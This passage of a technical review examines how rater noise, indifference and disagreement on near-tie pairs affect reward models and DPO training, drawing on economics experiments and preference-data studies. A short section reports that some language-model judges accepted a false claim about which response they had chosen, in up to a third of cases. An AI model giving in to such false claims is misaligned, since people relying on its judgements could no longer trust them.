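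Length and formatting belong to the response, so the developer cannot swap them between A and B. If raters overrate length, the bias b grows with the difference in length, and their labels look exactly like those of people who sincerely want longer answers. A reward model with length among its features will learn the real weight plus the bias. Collecting only pairs with large gaps would make more of the labels correct but would not remove the bias from the weight. For example, if the better response in a pair with a gap of 2 wins 82 percent of the votes, the fitted gap is 1.5. Yan and colleagues describe active learning as particularly difficult in the setting they mention that is closest to this one, where a fixed share of labels can disagree with the best rule in any pattern.

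### Careless raters and hard items

The formulas above give every rater the same mistake rate. Dawid and Skene dropped that assumption in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which concerned doctors who record different answers about the same patient. Their method gives each observer a separate table of error rates. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates the error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Reliable observers therefore count for more. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, one rater who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs five opposing raters who are each right 60 percent of the time.

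The method does not account for item difficulty, which matters if an active learner assigns the questions. A perfectly careful rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better item 95 percent of the time at a gap of 3 and 55 percent at a gap of 0.2. If a developer sends the closest pairs to the best raters, those raters will look careless because their pairs are harder.

*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill et al., 2009) introduced GLAD, which adds item difficulty. The chance of a correct label is σ(α·β), where α is the rater's skill and β is how easy the item is. On a very hard item, β is close to zero and everybody guesses. If β is the size of the reward gap, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate scale for each rater. The information in a label is then α²p(1 − p), where p is now that rater's chance of choosing A. At a tie, a label from a rater with a skill of 2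 gives 16 times as much information as one from a rater with a skill of 0.5.

Crowd-BT, from Chen and colleagues' *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), treats skill as care instead. Rater k reports a Bradley-Terry judgement correctly with probability q and reverses it otherwise:

F(Δ) = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)(1 − σ(Δ)).

This model has constant error, with a separate rate for each person. The information at a tie is (2q − 1)²/4, where q is the probability that the person's answer is not reversed. This is 0.16 for q = 0.9 and zero for someone who always guesses. It is 0.25 for someone who reverses every answer, the same as for someone who makes no errors, because a developer who knows about the reversal can flip the labels.

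Under GLAD, a weak rater is still reliable on obvious pairs, so the developer should give the near ties to somebody else. Giving a weak rater easier pairs would not help under Crowd-BT, because the rater makes mistakes on those too.

All three methods estimate each rater's reliability from the agreement between raters' answers, so they need raters who answered some of the same questions, which is uncommon in reward model data. They also assume that raters' mistakes are independent. If most raters overrate length, the methods treat the shared error as correct and give a lower reliability estimate to any rater who doesn't make it.

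*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters first form a Bradley-Terry preference, and that distraction or some other outside cause then flips the label with a probability η that depends on the pair. A logistic regression predicts η from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the language model's current estimate of the reward gap. The regression can therefore learn an error rate that varies with the gap if the data contain that pattern. Training alternates between updating the flip predictor and updating the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

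The method changes how strongly each label affects training. If p is the chance the model currently gives to the recorded choice, the correction multiplies the label's usual effect by

(1 − 2η)p / [(1 − 2η)p + η].

With a mistake rate of η = 0.1, the factor scaling a label's effect on training is 0.88 when the model strongly expected the label (p = 0.9), 0.80 when it predicted an even split, and 0.44 when it expected the opposite (p = 0.1). For an even split the factor is 1 − 2η, so a near tie with a mistake rate of one half has no effect. Above one half, the method trains on the reversed label. Discounting surprising labels is sensible if the model is mostly right, but it also makes the model's errors harder to correct.

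Xu and colleagues trained models on data with up to 40 percent of the labels flipped, where the flips depended on each pair's features. The table gives results with 40 percent of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by a language model. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs for which the trained model ranks the preferred response higher. The win rate compares its answers with those of the model before preference training.

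| Language model | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, flip model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, flip model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 52% | 71% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 79% | 56% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 78% | 35% | 59% |

The gains are large, but the experiment does not test near ties, because the team removed the pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, nearly a third of the training set, before adding flips. The simulated flips also followed the kind of rule the predictor could learn. The labels most at risk of being flipped were always flipped, and the predictor used response length to find them.

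A run without added flips is more relevant because it kept the close pairs in the training data and let the predictor use all its features, including the estimated gap. With Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from 68 to 73 percent, while the win rate stayed at 67 percent. The test pairs again excluded close ones, so it is unclear whether the method learned anything useful about near ties.

A deeper difficulty is that the labels alone can't distinguish a weak preference from a stronger one obscured by mistakes. If 60 percent of raters choose A, they may prefer it 60 to 40 and make no mistakes, or prefer it 70 to 30 and flip a quarter of their labels. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that training finds the right flip rates if the preferences are right. Since the method starts with neither, it has to assume that the flip rate is a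 simple function of a few features.

The table below compares the kinds of mistake. "Information" in the table means information about the gap Δ when the developer knows the error model, including the size of any bias.

| Kind of mistake | Information at Δ = 0 | At Δ = 1 | At Δ = 2 | Do more labels on a pair reveal the better item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the Bradley-Terry model | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.105 | Yes |
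| Constant error, ε = 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.045 | Yes |
| Gap-dependent error, η = 0.3·exp(−\|Δ\|) | 0.040 | 0.192 | 0.127 | Yes, but slowly for near ties |
| Guessing below a gap of 0.5, Bradley-Terry above | 0 | 0.197 | 0.105 | Not below the threshold |
| Bias against A, b = −0.5 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.149 | Only after correcting for b, if A is better by less than 0.5 |
| Low skill in GLAD, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.049 | Yes, but slowly |
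| Careless rater in Crowd-BT, q = 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.008 | Yes, but slowly |

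## How people judge nearly equal items

An even split can come from changeable preferences, lasting disagreement or mistakes. Each would lead to a different pattern of answers when raters see the same pair again. Economists have tested people on repeated choices for decades, mostly with gambles. Studies of language-model outputs are newer and mostly compare different raters' answers.

### What each explanation predicts

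The table shows how often two answers would match in four pure cases, assuming raters split evenly on a pair when the items appear in random order.

| Reason for the even split | Same rater, same order | Same rater, order swapped | Two raters, random order | Effect of more time, pay or expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is a fresh 50/50 draw | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Half the raters firmly prefer A and half B | 100% | 100% | 50% | None |
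| Every rater picks whichever item comes first | 100% | 0% | 50% | Possibly a weaker pull |
| One item is better, but raters miss the difference and guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | More votes for the better item |

One label per pair cannot distinguish these cases. Adding more raters doesn't help either, because two raters agree half the time in every row. The developer has to ask the same rater to judge the pair again, swap the order of the items, or change the working conditions.

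Real raters will be a mixture. Let q be one rater's chance of choosing A, and m the average of q over all raters. That rater's answers on two occasions match with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the answers of two different raters match with probability m² + (1 − m)². Averaged over raters, the difference is

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of q.

The difference is zero if all raters have the same chance of choosing A, and 50 percentage points if half always choose A and half always choose B. A researcher can average it over many pairs, so no single pair needs many labels. With 400 repeated answers, each on a different pair, the estimate of self-agreement would be accurate to within about 5 points.

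This calculation cannot distinguish indifference from a real difference that raters miss. To tell them apart, the researcher has to give raters more time, money or training and see whether the votes move towards one item. If the share choosing the better item rises from 50 to 80 percent, two raters will agree 68 percent of the time.

### People who answer the same question twice

Carbone and Hey reanalysed the repeated-choice experiment from Hey and Orme's *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994). Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues write in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (2010) that people in such experiments commonly reverse 15 to 30 percent of their answers, whereas someone who tossed a coin every time would reverse half.

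In a 1998 experiment by Loomes and Sugden, 92 people each chose between two gambles in 45 pairs, and faced every pair twice. In 40 of the pairs, each gamble had some advantage over the other. On those pairs, people reversed their first answer 676 times out of 3,680, or 18.4 percent. This rate would result if everyone had about a 90 percent chance of picking their usual favourite in every pair. It would also result if people tossed a coin on 37 percent of the pairs and always gave the same answer on the rest.

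In the other five pairs, one gamble was plainly better. Usually it offered a 5-point higher chance of the best prize and a 5-point lower chance of the worst. The expected values were mostly closer together than in the first 40 pairs, yet people chose the worse gamble only 13 times in 920, or 1.4 percent. So a small gap did not make people inconsistent when they could see which option was better. The same presumably holds for two responses that are identical except for a spelling mistake in one of them.

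This result also limits how much carelessness can explain. If people slipped on 1.4 percent of all questions, slips would cause reversals on about 3 percent of the other pairs, far short of 18 percent. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared models of varying preference, added noise and constant error on two samples of 46 people. They recommended allowing for occasional slips in any model of choice, but thought they were rare.

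Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues designed their 2010 experiment to separate a varying preference from noise added to a fixed one. People valued six gambles in two ways, six times each, by naming either a sure sum of money or a chance of winning €120 that they considered equal to the gamble. If a gamble is hard to value, both kinds of answer should vary widely. If the person's appetite for risk varies, the riskier of two gambles should have more variable money values but less variable probability values, because a chance of winning €120 is itself a gamble and a cautious mood lowers the appeal of both. The researchers concluded that the usual added-noise models did not suit their data and that varying preference fitted better. They also found intransitive choices (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) that were too systematic for any theory of errors to explain.

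### Switching within seconds

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested why people switch answers by giving 80 students ten questions about gambles and repeating them within a single session. In the first part, each question came up three times in the same form, without warning and with other questions in between. Later, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew that they would. A person's mood can change over a week, but it hardly changes in the few seconds between these back-to-back repeats. One randomly drawn answer from the two parts counted for money.

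Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent did so even when the repetitions were announced and came in a row. Nearly all the switching was on four questions that Agranov and Ortoleva had chosen because neither gamble was clearly better.

On each hard question in the first part, between 39 and 51 percent of the students gave mixed answers. Someone who answered by tossing a fair coin three times would give mixed answers 75 percent of the time. If every student either tossed a fair coin or had a firm preference, 52 to 68 percent of them tossed a coin. A large minority may therefore have had a settled answer, even though the questions were picked for their difficulty.

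The size of the gap explained little of the switching, as two of the questions show. Each gamble in the table pays one of four equally likely amounts in tokens, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar.

| First gamble | Second gamble | Difference in expected value | Students with mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 18, 18 | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 38, 38, 38, 77 | 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% |

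The gap in the first pair is far smaller, but one gamble is at least as good as the other whatever happens. The second pair requires a trade-off between safety and a larger prize. Expected value is a poor measure of what a gamble is worth to a cautious person, so Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated each student's attitude to risk and calculated utilities from it. Whether a question was hard remained the strongest predictor of inconsistent choices. This is a serious complication for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts votes from the gap alone, but people here were inconsistent mainly when each option was better in a different way.

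Most of the students who switched within seconds said afterwards that they did so deliberately, typically to hedge, and 29 percent of all students paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin decide. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most people in their experiment wanted to randomise. The announcement may have encouraged this, since a person who hears the same question three times may suspect that the experimenter expects varied answers. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney reports contrary evidence from an experiment designed to separate three reasons for mixing options. Ordinary inconsistency explained most of the mixing, while hedging and an inability to rank the options explained only a small part.

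Raters of language-model outputs have less reason to hedge, because they usually don't live with the response they choose, but the finding still matters to them because higher stakes did not remove the inconsistency. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked one hard question with prizes ten times as large, half the participants still gave mixed answers, about as many as before. If inattention had caused the switching, the larger prizes should have reduced it. Participants also gave mixed answers to questions that didn't involve gambles, with 34 percent doing so on a single question about earlier or later payments and 42 percent on one about dividing money between people.

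People can also be willing to randomise over a wide range of values. In a later experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed and varied the other in steps, letting people randomise at each step. Most people randomised on most questions, over ranges they call "very large". This looks more like a threshold than a single point of indifference. If raters behave the same way, their votes on many pairs with a moderate gap will be as uninformative as votes on exact ties.

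*Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001) found that choices between gambles became less noisy with repetition for some participants but not for others. Raters who become more consistent were probably still working out their preferences or learning the task at first. For the others, more experience with near ties would not make the labels more consistent.

### What response times can add

Repeating questions requires more labels, but software can record how long each answer takes with almost no extra effort. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, use response times to find out which option people prefer without assuming a particular shape for the noise. Their method relies on people's tendency to decide faster when one option seems much better.

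Suppose 60 raters choose A after about 40 seconds each, and 40 choose B after about 10 seconds. A has the majority, but its supporters took longer, so they probably saw little difference between the two. If a slow answer reflects a perceived gap of 0.2 and a fast one a gap of 2, the average gap in A's favour is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.68, so the average preference is for B.

To rule out such a reversal, the researcher compares how many raters have chosen A and how many have chosen B by each point in time. If at least as many have chosen A as B within 10 seconds, within 20, and by every other point, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's, because at every strength of feeling, at least as many raters feel that strongly about A as about B. In the example, B leads 40 to 0 after 10 seconds, so the votes don't establish that A is better. Under stronger assumptions about the noise,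 the method can also predict how often people will choose each option in pairs they have not yet seen.

When raters split evenly, response times could show whether they are indifferent or divided into opposed camps, even with only one answer per person. Two groups with firm, opposite preferences should both answer quickly, while indifferent raters should answer slowly. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the approach to groups of survey respondents and also uses it to measure response bias.

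Response time can be a misleading measure of preference strength when raters are in a hurry. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) cite earlier experiments in which people took longer to choose between gambles of similar utility and made more errors when they took longer. A close pair can cause both the delay and the errors, so this does not mean that thinking longer causes errors. But their own model predicts that people will not spend valuable time on choices that hardly matter. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison has a reason to guess quickly on a near tie, and that guess can be mistaken for a firm preference because it was quick.

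A 500-word response takes minutes to check, so response time also depends on whether the rater reads it carefully or skims it. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements and response times of 30 people comparing phone contracts. Models that used both kinds of data matched the participants' preferences better than models that used only their choices. Eye tracking could show whether a rater ever looked at the sentence in which two responses differ, but few labelling projects could afford it.

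### When raters of language-model outputs disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined why raters disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's raters could call a pair a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the team treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

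A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Agreement between raters was low in both datasets, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

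Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes. One pair can have several.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
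| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals of different kinds | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that more than 75 percent of disagreements involve matters such as taste or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. Their method doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because they inferred the causes by reading the responses. A difference in length shows that a rater could reasonably prefer either response, but not that the raters who disagreed had settled views on length. Those raters might have answered differently the next day, and having them repeat the comparisons would settle whether their preferences were stable.

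The headline percentages don't establish lasting disagreement either. Four raters who all follow the Bradley-Terry model at a gap of 2 would fail to be unanimous on 40 percent of pairs by chance alone. Strong votes in opposite directions are better evidence. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Small fluctuations around indifference would rarely produce such votes, so raters probably do have a lasting disagreement about many of these pairs. Other pairs may contain a serious error that only some of the raters noticed.

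The definition of a diverging pair is a major limitation for studying near ties. Zhang and colleagues excluded every pair on which all the votes were ties or slight preferences. These pairs are the most likely to have a reward gap close to zero, and the taxonomy does not cover the reasons raters disagree on them.

### How reward models score ties and disputes

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, using either the majority verdict or every rater's label separately. On 500 held-out pairs per dataset, they recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

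| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a preference | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models were too decisive on ties, although less so than on clear preferences. Since the measure always uses the higher-scored response, it cannot fall below 50 percent, and even small random errors in the scores would push the average on true ties above that. A figure of 58 percent corresponds to a score gap of only 0.3. The 66 percent from majority labels corresponds to a gap of 0.7, which is harder to attribute to random error. For one of two large, publicly released reward models, the measure was 76 percent on ties and 84 percent on agreed preferences.

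Zhang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models predicted score gaps about as large for pairs on which raters disagreed as for pairs on which raters agreed. A pair with disagreement had a smaller predicted gap than a pair with agreement 44 to 49 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent. A developer who looks for contested pairs among those with similar scores will therefore do no better than chance.

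Models that predict a spread of opinions for each response did somewhat better. One that predicts a mean and a variance reached 62 percent on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2. Another, which predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65 percent on HelpSteer2. Rater disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text of the responses, which would be surprising if it came only from random mistakes.

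Language models acting as judges also tend to avoid declaring ties. On pairs that most human raters had called ties, the model judge in this study named a winner 43 percent of the time in MultiPref and 52 percent in HelpSteer2. On pairs where raters' preferences diverged, it named a winner 74 and 57 percent of the time, respectively. These figures don't show that people could see any difference the judge found.

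### A swapped choice that most raters did not notice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another option. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested it on 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After some comparisons, a new page showed the worker the chosen response and asked for a justification. After four of the 20, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

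Participants failed to object in 91 percent of the 200 swaps, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 86 to 94 percent. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four. Their written justifications fell into four groups:

- 9 percent pointed out that this was not the response they had chosen.
- 34.5 percent gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen.
- 21 percent gave reasons that matched the swapped response.
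- 35.5 percent were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".

Only the 21 percent clearly show people defending a choice they had not made. In one case, a participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped response, which calls Lucifer a planet. The people in the second group evidently remembered something of their original choice and may not have read the new page closely. The page showed only one response, which made a swap easier to miss.

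Wu argues that preferences are partly constructed when someone asks for them. The experiment is consistent with that, but it does not measure how often labels are wrong. Ordinary labelling software records the first choice and does not swap the responses. Someone who fails to notice a swap might still make the same choice every time they see the pair. The human results are also not broken down by how close the responses were, so they cannot show that near ties are more vulnerable.

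The study's participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56 percent of the time, a result that is more informative about unreliable labels than the study's more prominent number. If the old and new raters had the same chance of choosing the likelier response on every pair, that chance would be about 67 percent, equivalent to a gap of 0.7. Anthropic had already dropped the comparisons with the weakest stated preferences, so the low agreement is not due to pairs that the original raters saw as near ties. However, the two groups may have had different instructions, and casual online workers may take less care.

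Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. After a model chose a response and explained why, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 percent. When the models gave no reasons for their choices, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 percent.

The paper reports that models changed their first preference more often when it was weak, and concludes that close calls are the most vulnerable. But it counts a preference as strong if it matched the human label and weak if it didn't. A model can disagree with the label and still have a strong preference, so the result shows little about near ties.

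### Wrong labels and shrinking score gaps

To test how much unreliable labels matter, Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the same dataset after randomly swapping some of the labels. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent, 4.5 points with 30 percent, and 17.4 points with 50 percent, where it reached chance. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when 16 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

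Wu treats the halved gap as a sign of damage that the usual accuracy test misses. The constant-error formula predicts much of this shrinkage, since under it a very small gap halves when 25 percent of labels are wrong and a gap of 3 halves at 15 percent. Accuracy barely changes at first because the order of the responses stays the same. Smaller gaps still matter in reinforcement learning because they weaken the reward relative to the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

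In another run, Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels, either on the pairs with the smallest margins or on those with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the distant pairs left most of it intact. This is puzzling because, under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing all the labels on a pair that splits 95 to 5 should do far more harm than reversing them on one that splits 55 to 45. The run also overstates the harm confused raters would do, since people who guess get about half their labels right, and here every selected label was reversed.

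### Position and length

An experiment with identical stockings comes close to a pure test of how position affects choices between tied items. Wu reports that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by citing differences in quality that did not exist.

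Odds of four to one correspond to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.4. If position affected comparisons of two responses as strongly, raters would choose the response in the favoured position 60 percent of the time even when the other response was better by 1 on the same scale. Two language-model responses differ far more than identical stockings do, so the effect of position is probably smaller for them.

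Length is harder to classify as a bias. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier work in which raters favoured longer responses on average, but finds that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A preference for length shared by all raters would not create such disagreements. If half of them want more detail and half want less, the average effect of length on a near tie can be zero even though every rater chooses by length.

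A correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length is not enough to show that raters favoured long answers. When Wu's reward models were trained on the original labels, their scores correlated with length at 0.16. The correlation was 0.29 with 30 percent of labels swapped. With half the labels swapped, the ordinary correlation fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation was 0.39. Labels swapped at that rate contain no systematic information about quality or length, so that model's tendency to score longer answers higher must have come from the network or its training.

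### Which explanation fits which near tie

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, arrange labelling tasks by how much they depend on the rater's own views. Tasks with an observable answer, such as counting the words in a document, depend on those views least. Tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave some items ambiguous fall in the middle. Judgements such as whether a text is sexist depend on the rater's views most, because they draw on a person's background and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll recommend treating disagreement as noise in the first kind of task and recording it as information in the last. A single comparison of two responses can involve all three kinds, so the developer has to consider how the responses differ.

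When two responses differ in one small but visible way, raters will rarely disagree. The best evidence for this is that people erred only 1.4 percent of the time when one gamble was plainly better than the other.

If two responses are near-duplicates and neither has a visible advantage, raters are most likely indifferent. They then guess or follow an irrelevant cue such as position, as people did in the stocking study. Swapping the order of the responses will show whether position decided the votes.

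Mistakes matter most when the difference between items is hard to see, as when raters miss a detail that a summary invented. Zhang and colleagues found factual errors and broken output in 14 to 24 percent of the disagreements they examined. In Mu and colleagues' test with robot clips, accuracy against a known reward fell as the gap between clips shrank.

Disagreements over trade-offs in length, format or tone are harder to attribute to one cause. The experiments with gambles suggest that many people would contradict themselves on such pairs, even when paying attention. The strong opposing votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest that some raters also have lasting differences in taste. Expertise does not seem to remove the disagreement, since the two experts on a MultiPref comparison gave different verdicts about half the time. A reasonable guess is that changes in each rater's own preferences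 explain most of the splits made up of slight votes, while lasting differences between raters explain more of the splits with strong votes on both sides. To test either part of this guess, researchers would need to show the same pairs to the same raters again.

Differences in question format can easily distort comparisons of rater agreement. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people judged generated videos. Their raw agreement was 55 percent when they compared two videos and 77 percent when they passed or failed a single video. Most of that difference comes from chance. The kappa values imply that random answers would agree about 30 percent of the time on comparisons and 55 percent on pass or fail, apparently because the comparison form had more options. After correcting for chance, agreement was still lower for comparisons, with a kappa of 0.35 against 0.49. Lian and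 colleagues attribute the lower agreement to pairs of similar quality, which is plausible, but they don't report agreement separately for close and distant pairs.

Raters can split evenly on an ambiguous prompt even when none of them is indifferent or careless. For example, HelpSteer2 includes a prompt to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command prompt. Raters who read the request differently will choose differently, and each choice is right for that reading. A developer could raise agreement with a guideline on which reading to use, but Kraus and Kroll warn that agreement obtained this way can mean little. They describe a study of television violence in which detailed coding rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas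 Ranger*.

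## What near-tie labels do to trained models

Inconsistent raters are a problem for a developer only if their labels make the trained model worse. To test whether they do, researchers usually sort labeled pairs by reward gap and compare models trained on different parts of the data. The true gaps are unknown, so researchers estimate each one by subtracting a model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one. This signed gap is positive when the model scores the chosen response higher and negative when it scores the rejected one higher.

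A near tie has a signed gap close to zero. At a signed gap of −3, the model clearly favors one response and the label favors the other. Several papers put both kinds of pair at the "hard" end of the same ranking, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

### Reward models trained on one slice of the data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same labels, in different random orders, and averaged the ten signed gaps for each pair. In one near tie, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses are clarifying questions, one about what kind of running the user is interested in and the other about what kind of program they are looking for. The average gap for this pair was 0.003, with a standard deviation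 of 0.22 across the ten models. For a pair about a singer's home address, the average gap was 9.16 in favour of refusing.

The ten models differed least on pairs in the middle of the ranking. Little model uncertainty therefore remained about near ties, so a rule such as BALD would have been unlikely to select them again. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative average gap, even though the models had trained on those labels.

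Wang and colleagues then cut the training data into ten equal parts by signed gap, trained a new reward model on each part and tested it on held-out labels. Models trained on the lowest fifth of the data did worse than chance. Those trained on the next fifth, with gaps around zero, were about 50 percent accurate. The rest of the data produced useful models, although the top tenth did not produce the best one. They also had GPT-4 judge held-out pairs in groups of 500. It agreed with the human label on 16.4 percent of the pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4 percent of those near zero and 95.6 percent of those with the highest.

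The models that sorted the labels had learned from those same labels, and the sorting would produce much the same pattern even if no rater ever made a mistake. It therefore doesn't show that a fifth of the labels are wrong and another fifth worthless. Suppose every label is a sincere Bradley-Terry choice and every pair has a gap of 1.1. Raters then choose the lower-scored response 25 percent of the time. Good reward models give each of those labels a signed gap of −1.1, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking. A new model trained only on these labels learns to prefer the lower-scored response every time. In the full data, the same labels are useful because they stop the fitted gap from growing without limit.

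Near ties alone can't train a reward model, even if the labels are faithful. If reward is a weighted sum of features and every pair is an exact tie, the correct weights predict a 50 percent split on every pair, and so do the same weights with their signs reversed. The labels can't distinguish between the two, so 50 percent accuracy in a model trained on them is no evidence that the labels were bad. A fairer test of the labels would add near ties to a set of clearer pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they found that low-confidence labels still helped a little.

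The GPT-4 comparison is less circular because the ten models had not trained on the held-out labels. When these models confidently contradict a rater, GPT-4 usually does too. The rater may have made a mistake, or the language models may share a preference that the rater doesn't.

Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth made that part of the data useful for training, but the circular sorting would also predict this, so the runs on the full data are more informative. In those runs, reward models trained on the original labels scored higher on the original held-out labels, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting the noise. Models trained with the suspect labels flipped or softened gave steadier results on held-out labels from GPT-4. The correction seems to have reduced agreement with Anthropic's raters somewhat while making agreement with GPT-4 steadier.

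### Small gaps without human raters

Two later experiments used no human annotators. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had language models write 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model, ArmoRM. They selected seven responses per prompt: the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These form 21 kinds of pair. For each of four starting models, they used DPO to train a separate model on each kind of pair, always treating the higher-scored response as the chosen one.

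The trained models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges their answers against those of a reference model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2 percent when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was two below. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6 percent. The training loss stalled on the closest pairs, so the model barely learned to tell the two responses apart. Even so, no kind of pair made a model worse than it was before training.

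Pairing the best response with the worst, which gives the widest score gap, produced the lowest training loss but a win rate about three points below the top result. In a later run with 400 responses per prompt, Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with the worst of five drawn at random. If scores are normally distributed, this shrinks the average gap from about 5.9 standard deviations to about 4.1. The win rate was 49.1 percent, compared with 42.0 percent when the best was paired with the worst of all 400.

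In this experiment, the quality of the rejected response changes along with the gap. In the narrow pair, the rejected response is better than about 84 percent of what the model writes, and DPO trains the model away from it, so some of the damage may come from discouraging good answers.

Chen, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with image generators in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025). They generated four images per prompt, which makes six possible pairs, and scored the images with the reward model ImageReward. Training on the pair with the largest score gap improved the generator fastest and gave the best final result. Training on the pair with the smallest gap improved it slowly, and training on all six pairs fell in between. They explain this with an example of four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. DPO treats the order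 of the last two as just as certain as the order of the first two, though a difference of 0.02 may be smaller than the noise in human annotation.

In both experiments, the labels came from the same scores that defined the gaps, not from human annotators, so every label was correct by that standard. Near ties were still poor training data. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a label on two responses that hardly differ gives little information about the weights and prevents little loss of reward. The experiments don't show how much worse the results would have been if people had also been guessing.

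### Opposite ends of the same ranking

The implicit reward that DPO gives a response is

β · log(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the starting model),

where β is a constant the developer sets. The implicit gap is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Two papers from 2025 rank pairs by the signed implicit gap, and one throws away what the other keeps.

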